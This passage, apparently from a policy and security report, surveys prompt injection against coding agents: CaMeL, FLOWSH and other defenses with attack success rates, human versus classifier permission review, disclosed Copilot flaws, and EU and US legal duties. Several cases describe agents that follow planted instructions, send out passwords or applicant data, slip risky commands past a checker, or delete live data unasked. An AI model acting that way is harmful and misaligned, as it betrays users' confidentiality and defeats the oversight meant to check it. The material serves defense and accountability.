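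Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Two of 432 attacks succeeded. Randori's model can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable, but only before it reads any outside data. This exception lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block, but it also gives attackers a small opening.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of systems with and without CaMeL. They ran 949 attacks per model on systems in which one agent delegates work to others, with no policies switched on.

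| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models had the least to gain from CaMeL because they resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The benchmark may understate CaMeL's benefit, however. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it uses fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large tests. A single CaMeL agent keeps to its plan however the attacker words the text.

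The attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all exploited handoffs between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the second agent pasted the summary into its request to a third, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. After that, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

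### From CaMeL to coding tools

Some follow-up work tries to reduce these drawbacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs. In one example, a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent reached that step, possibly after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan in advance, finds one that breaks the rule and has the model repair it. Foerster and colleagues kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on their computer-use tasks, which shows that early planning still greatly reduces performance when the agent cannot predict what it will find.

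FLOWSH is more relevant to code generators because it works with the shell. It is hard to tell what a command will do by reading it, since one command can start many other programs. FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox and records which files and websites it actually uses. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and FLOWSH has checked them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that has reached someone else's server. It also stores the labels with the files, so a private document stays private in later sessions.

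Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. On 17 office-type tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower. None of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output. Giving the attacker full control tests the principle better than a list of planted prompts because it assumes the manipulation has completely succeeded. But the researchers tried only 19 attacks, and they were testing their own system.

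Similar controls are starting to appear in products, mostly as experiments. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. It also worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental checks to Copilot's command-line agent. The Copilot checks cover only some of the tools on GitHub's server and none on other MCP servers. The Agent Framework treats a source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This is convenient, but one missing label can let a stranger's text or a private file past the policy. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled sources as untrusted instead.

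### Narrow tokens, isolation and secret scanning

Without waiting for these systems, teams can apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. An agent that answers public issues can have a token for the public repository alone, while another agent handles private code and cannot post in public. Neither agent would then have the combination of permissions that made GitLost possible.

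This protection takes little effort to set up and is easy to check, but it rules out useful combinations, such as letting the public agent look up answers in private documentation. *Authority Is Not a String* also criticises current coding agents for applying one policy to a whole task, which prevents two agents working on it from having different powers. Teams that want this separation may have to run the agents as separate jobs.

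Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do on the user's machine. An agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, cannot open the developer's personal folders or saved keys unless someone has made them available there. But isolation does not prevent misuse of permitted functions, as Tallam and Miller point out. For example, an isolated agent that is allowed to send email can still email a secret.

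Restrictions on network access have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to compare a confidential project with research papers from the web, one of which contains a planted instruction. A permissive sandbox lets the agent finish the task but also send the project's design to the attacker. A strict sandbox prevents the theft but blocks the papers or the design document, so the agent cannot do the comparison. A list of approved websites does not solve this, because it does not restrict what the agent sends. The list is still useful for jobs with predictable needs, such as running a project's tests, which may need only one or two addresses.

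GitHub added secret scanning to its MCP server in August 2025. If the scan finds a secret in the data, GitHub blocks the call by default and gives the user a link to proceed anyway. The feature is free on all plans and easy to use, so there is little reason to go without it. It is a useful last check, but it only looks for keys. At launch, it covered only GitHub's remote MCP server, and GitHub warned that data could still leak through channels it does not scan.

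### Do people catch what the software misses?

When a policy blocks an action, many of these systems leave the decision to a person. Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code has the most detailed evidence on how well this works, although the company published it to support replacing most permission prompts with its auto mode classifier.

For the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89.0%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

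The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through. The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files, since they had nothing at stake and were paid to complete a study. But the decline over each session fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had already described.

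Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, out of every 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions would be harmful, which would reverse the result. Anthropic does not report how often sessions in each mode were flagged or how many sessions it examined. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment is therefore much better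 evidence than these percentages that the classifier outperforms people at spotting dangerous commands.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version of the classifier missed 81% of risky actions in a stress test using deliberately ambiguous situations. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

People seem to pay more attention to broader, less frequent questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they show that users read the plans. FLOWSH therefore asks less often and tells the user which protected files would change or where confidential data might go. A developer has a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong destination when asked twice a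 day, but probably not when asked fifty times an hour.

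## What data protection and AI law require, and who must fix a flaw

If these measures fail and a coding agent publishes personal data, most of the legal responsibility in the EU falls on the organisation using the agent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no special rules for AI agents, so its rules cover a leak through an agent just as they cover one through a misaddressed email.

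In an invented example, a Dutch furniture shop uses a coding agent to answer bug reports in its public GitHub repository. A developer has left a test file with the names, home addresses and orders of 3,000 customers in a private repository. A stranger posts a bug report with planted instructions, and the agent copies the file into a public comment, as GitHub's agent did with a harmless file in GitLost.

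### Who is responsible for the customers' data

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. The shop is the controller because it collected the records for its own business and chose to use the agent. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a controller or a processor.

The agent vendor's role depends on what it does with the data. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers for a business customer is normally a processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the vendor must follow the shop's instructions and help with security and breach notices. If the vendor also trains its own models on the shop's prompts, it becomes a controller for that training. If the shop downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model's developer never receives the records and is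 neither a controller nor a processor.

If an employee uses a personal account for this work, the shop probably has no processing contract with the vendor, which would breach Article 28 even if no one manipulates a prompt.

The thief who copies the records also becomes a controller and in theory owes the customers all of a controller's duties under the GDPR. Regulators can rarely find such thieves, so in practice they deal with the shop.

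### Security and design

Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers stole data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that it was adequate, and cannot avoid paying compensation merely because outsiders caused the harm.

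The furniture shop would struggle to prove this. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has warned about indirect prompt injection since 2023, and GitHub itself warns about agents that combine private data with untrusted content. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak at almost no cost. The shop would have a much stronger case if it had used such a token and the attacker had exploited an unknown flaw in GitHub's software.

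A regulator would also want to know why a test file contained real customers' data. The GDPR limits the use of personal data to what a task needs, and invented records would have worked just as well for the developer.

Article 25 of the GDPR covers design and default settings. By default, a controller must not let personal data reach an unlimited number of people unless the person concerned acts to allow it. An agent that can post private files publicly without anyone's approval is hard to reconcile with that rule. But Article 25 binds the controller, not the software maker. The GDPR's introduction encourages software makers to design for data protection but does not oblige them to. A controller can therefore break the law by keeping a setting that the vendor was free to ship.

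Fines for breaking Articles 25, 28 or 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Customers can also sue for compensation, and the Bulgarian ruling allows them to claim for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data.

### Telling the regulator and the customers

The shop's duty to report does not depend on whether anyone manipulated the agent, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure. A leak like PixelLeak, which had no attacker, would count as a breach if the images showed identifiable people.

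Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an employee sees the public comment at 10:00 on a Tuesday and recognises the file, the shop has until 10:00 on Friday. If a stranger sends only a vague warning, the shop may first investigate briefly, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The shop can send an incomplete first notice and add the missing details later. Deleting the comment does not remove the duty to notify, since someone may already have copied the file.

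A vendor acting as processor has to alert the shop without undue delay once it knows of a breach. But the vendor may never notice a breach that happens through a posted comment, because posting comments is one of the agent's normal tasks.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A list of furniture orders could help a fraudster pose as the shop, but for most customers the risk is probably not high. A similar list from an online pharmacy would reveal illnesses, so the pharmacy would have to tell its customers. But even the furniture shop may have a customer hiding from a violent former partner. It cannot identify that person from a list of orders, so it would be safer to tell everyone.

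A leaked database key contains no personal data, but the shop must report a breach if a stranger has used the key to read customer records. Without access logs, the shop may be unable to rule that out. Private code without personal data falls outside these rules, so the README that Noma published in GitLost would not have required a notice.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

None of these duties changed in 2026, but several probably will. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, and the threshold for notification would rise to focus on higher-risk incidents.

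The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have treated some data as non-personal even if it could be used to identify someone.

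The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, explains the governments' thinking in the most detail. Earlier drafts raised the threshold for reporting breaches but kept the existing 72-hour deadline, so that regulators would still hear quickly about the worst ones. The Council's presidency then changed the draft deadline to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the October position still includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies report.

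| | Furniture shop | Online pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator today | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Tell customers today | Probably not required | Yes |
| Notify the regulator under the June draft | Probably not required | Yes, within 96 hours |

The extra day will make little difference. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) says first notices are brief anyway, because companies need longer than either deadline to investigate. The threshold matters more, because under the draft the furniture shop could decide that the risk was not high and tell nobody, even though it would have little idea who had copied the file. Regulators would then receive fewer reports of small leaks through coding agents and learn less about how often they happen. The EU's data protection bodies nevertheless support the breach proposals, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification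 Omnibus*, a set of presentation slides.

The June draft would also help the shop by extending Article 25 to processors, so a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers would be legally required to design it for data protection. This would cover many commercial coding agents, including those that run commands on the customer's computer, as long as the vendor's servers process the customer's data.

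### Does a model contain personal data?

The Council's draft also states that developing an AI model may count as a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data without consent. This concerns the model's training, while the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 addressed the separate issue of whether the finished model still contains personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority made a serious argument in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Nobody can look up a birth date in the model as they could in a database.

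The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract a person's data from the model itself, and an insignificant probability that such data comes out in answers to prompts, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they can ask for the results of tests with known attacks.

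This standard would be hard for many code models to meet, because the EDPB's test covers the kind of deliberate extraction that Niu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues carried out. Output that matched real data only by chance would not count against a model. But the EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant", so regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a model passes if it repeats one real birth date in a million answers.

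If a model is not anonymous, people can ask its developer to correct or erase their data. The developer would then have to filter the model's answers, try to make it unlearn the data, or retrain it. None of these methods is both cheap and reliable. If the training was unlawful, regulators can fine the developer or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model.

Companies that use someone else's model have a lighter duty. They should take reasonable steps to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, such as by finding out whether a court or regulator has ruled against it. A furniture shop, for example, can do little more than read the vendor's documents.

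### Which duties in the EU AI Act reach code generators

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is well suited to manipulated prompts, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, and few code generators are high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output. It mentions inputs designed to make a model fail and attacks on confidentiality, which would cover both prompt injection and the extraction of memorised data.

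The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as choosing job applicants, grading students or controlling the safety of a machine. Writing software is not a listed use, but a code generator could become part of a high-risk system if an employer used its records to evaluate programmers' performance. If a hospital supplier uses an agent to write software for a high-risk medical device, Article 15 applies to the device's AI, not to the agent.

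Even these duties do not apply yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement that governments confirmed in May 2026, and the resulting amendment took effect in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

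Since August 2025, companies that build general-purpose models have had to document each model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties and lists assistance with cyberattacks among the risks to test for.

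A theft like the one in Mexico could count as a serious incident if it happened in the EU, because the Act's definition includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. The provider would report it to the AI Office. The Act does not clearly require the provider to warn the people whose data was stolen.

These rules apply to the model's developer, but many of a coding agent's safeguards are in the harness. A company that builds a harness around someone else's model has few duties under the AI Act unless it changes the model substantially.

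### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more of the harness. It applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It covers an installed coding agent and any remote service from the same maker that the agent needs to work. It probably does not cover a tool that people use only through a website.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available.

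| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller | A breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | An actively exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours |
| AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |

A proof of concept does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, because researchers who attack their own accounts are not malicious, so GitLost would not have required a report. If a criminal had used the same method against a real company, GitHub would have had to decide whether the weakness was in its product or in the customer's settings.

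The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. On a natural reading, this definition covers an agent's susceptibility to planted instructions, even if the user chose the settings. No court has ruled on the question yet. It will matter more from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will also have to ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities without delay.

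The EU's new product liability rules will give victims of leaks limited help. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not for a violation of privacy alone.

### The FTC inquiry and voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. States have their own breach notification rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios'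 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. A vendor that trains on customers' code after promising not to would be a classic case of deception. A jailbreak is harder for the FTC to pursue, because a company that admits its safeguards can fail has not deceived anyone. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The taxpayers whose data was in the Mexican files could not have avoided the theft, but they were not the vendor's customers, and they live abroad.

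The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what needs to be checked. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is not among the six.

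### When GitHub accepts a report and when it does not

Most of these laws don't specify who must fix an AI agent that follows a stranger's instructions. For now, vendors mostly decide this themselves through their rules for outside researchers.

GitHub pays for a prompt injection report only if the researcher demonstrates a concrete security effect, such as access to another customer's data or another repository, or an action that skips a required confirmation. Showing that planted text changed Copilot's output is not enough. GitHub's reasoning for suggested changes is "Copilot proposes; you decide", so a user who approves a bad suggestion is responsible for the result. For its MCP server, a researcher has to show that the server returned data the user's token should not give access to. The Invariant demonstration would not qualify, because the user's token did give access to the private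 repositories.

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a finding about Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. The researchers ran the agent in autopilot mode, where it works without asking for approval, and had it read one web page that contained hidden instructions. 28 seconds later, the contents of a file of production passwords had reached the researchers' server. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

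GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Heaton's summary, it told the technology site The Register that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. This argument has some merit, because the user had switched off the permission prompts and kept live passwords where the agent could access them, and GitHub cannot make a model immune to every page on the internet.

But people cannot judge whether a page is safe before they or their agent have read it, and programmers routinely read unfamiliar pages. "You decide" also does not describe autopilot, in which the user sees no proposal. GitHub rewards reports of actions that skip a required confirmation, but autopilot requires none, so researchers are least likely to qualify for a reward in the mode with the least protection.

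Adversa's strongest argument is about the choice of model. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. If users leave the model setting on automatic, GitHub picks the model, and according to Adversa the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one it is. GitHub could therefore reduce the risk by itself, for instance by sending autopilot sessions only to the models that refused. Heaton, who sells advice on AI tools, concludes that because the supplier has made the risk the customers' problem, they have to limit what the agent can reach, which is sound advice whoever is to blame.

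Microsoft and GitHub have fixed other reports that involved prompt injection:

| Report | Response |
|---|---|
| Copilot Chat, from the security company Tenable (October 2025) | Microsoft: not a vulnerability, because the user had marked the project as trusted |
| Copilot CLI, planted text could get commands past its checks (February 2026) | GitHub: a known issue without significant risk |
| Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment (February 2026) | Microsoft patched it |
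| Copilot CLI, check for harmless commands (2026) | GitHub patched it |
| Copilot CLI, web page read in autopilot (October 2026) | GitHub: not a vulnerability |

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes the oldest of these cases. Microsoft took about two months to decline the report. The Hacker News (2026) describes the Codespaces case, in which hidden instructions in an issue could have let an attacker take over a repository.

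The clearest case for a fix is the Copilot CLI flaw recorded in the National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2026-29783*. The tool had a check that sorted commands into harmless and risky ones, and a manipulated agent could get a risky command past it. GitHub could correct the check because it was ordinary software with a definite error. According to an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the tool now blocks such commands even in autopilot mode, so GitHub can evidently add protection to that mode when it decides to.

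The February report shows how uncertain the boundary is. Researchers had found that planted text could get past Copilot CLI's command checks and download malicious software. GitHub answered that this was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", as quoted in FeedBagel's *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*. GitHub later listed and patched a flaw with a very similar description, but it is unclear whether it was the same one.

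Companies therefore tend to accept responsibility when a control they built fails, but not when the model misjudges text and every control works as designed. Engineers then know what to fix, but a vendor that builds fewer controls also accepts responsibility for fewer flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to ship secure defaults could change that, because a missing control may then count as a flaw.

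### What security agencies advise

The security agencies of Germany, France, Britain and the United States largely agree that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection completely, but they differ on how much freedom to give an AI agent.

BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published *AI Coding Assistants* in October 2024. They recommend that organisations analyse the risks before introducing such tools, set rules against unapproved cloud services, and have experienced developers review the generated code. They also point out that a company whose programmers produce more code needs more people to check it.

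ANSSI's own recommendations on generative AI, from April 2024, are much stricter. They advise organisations to forbid AI-generated code from being run automatically in development environments or added automatically to repositories. Taken literally, this would rule out most coding agents as people now use them. The two agencies were more flexible in a joint paper of August 2025 on systems built around language models. They accept agents if these have minimal access, are isolated from other systems and are subject to human oversight for important decisions.

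Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete solution like the one for SQL injection. It advises designers to limit the damage with ordinary software controls, and suggests not using a language model for the task if the remaining risk is too great. This advice is more useful to a company than ANSSI's ban, because it allows an agent to run tests on harmless code while ruling out one that combines strangers' messages with customer records.

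The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also advises developers, in its 2025 classification of attacks on AI, to assume that a model exposed to untrusted text can be manipulated, and to design the rest of the system accordingly. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute reported that new attacks raised the success rate against an agent from 11% to 81% on one set of tasks. The agent ran on an older Claude model, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

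None of this advice is binding by itself, but it can affect a GDPR case. Article 32 refers to the state of the art, and a regulator can use published guidance to judge what a company should have known. The furniture shop could not easily claim that the attack was unforeseeable when neighbouring countries had been warning about it for years.

The agencies' view of who is responsible is closer to Adversa's than to GitHub's. In 2023, the NCSC and its US counterpart published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from many other countries, including BSI and ANSSI. Under these guidelines, providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users which risk they are accepting and how to use the product safely. GitHub warns users about untrusted content, but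 a user on the automatic setting who does not know which model is running cannot tell whether that model refused Adversa's attack or carried it out half the time.
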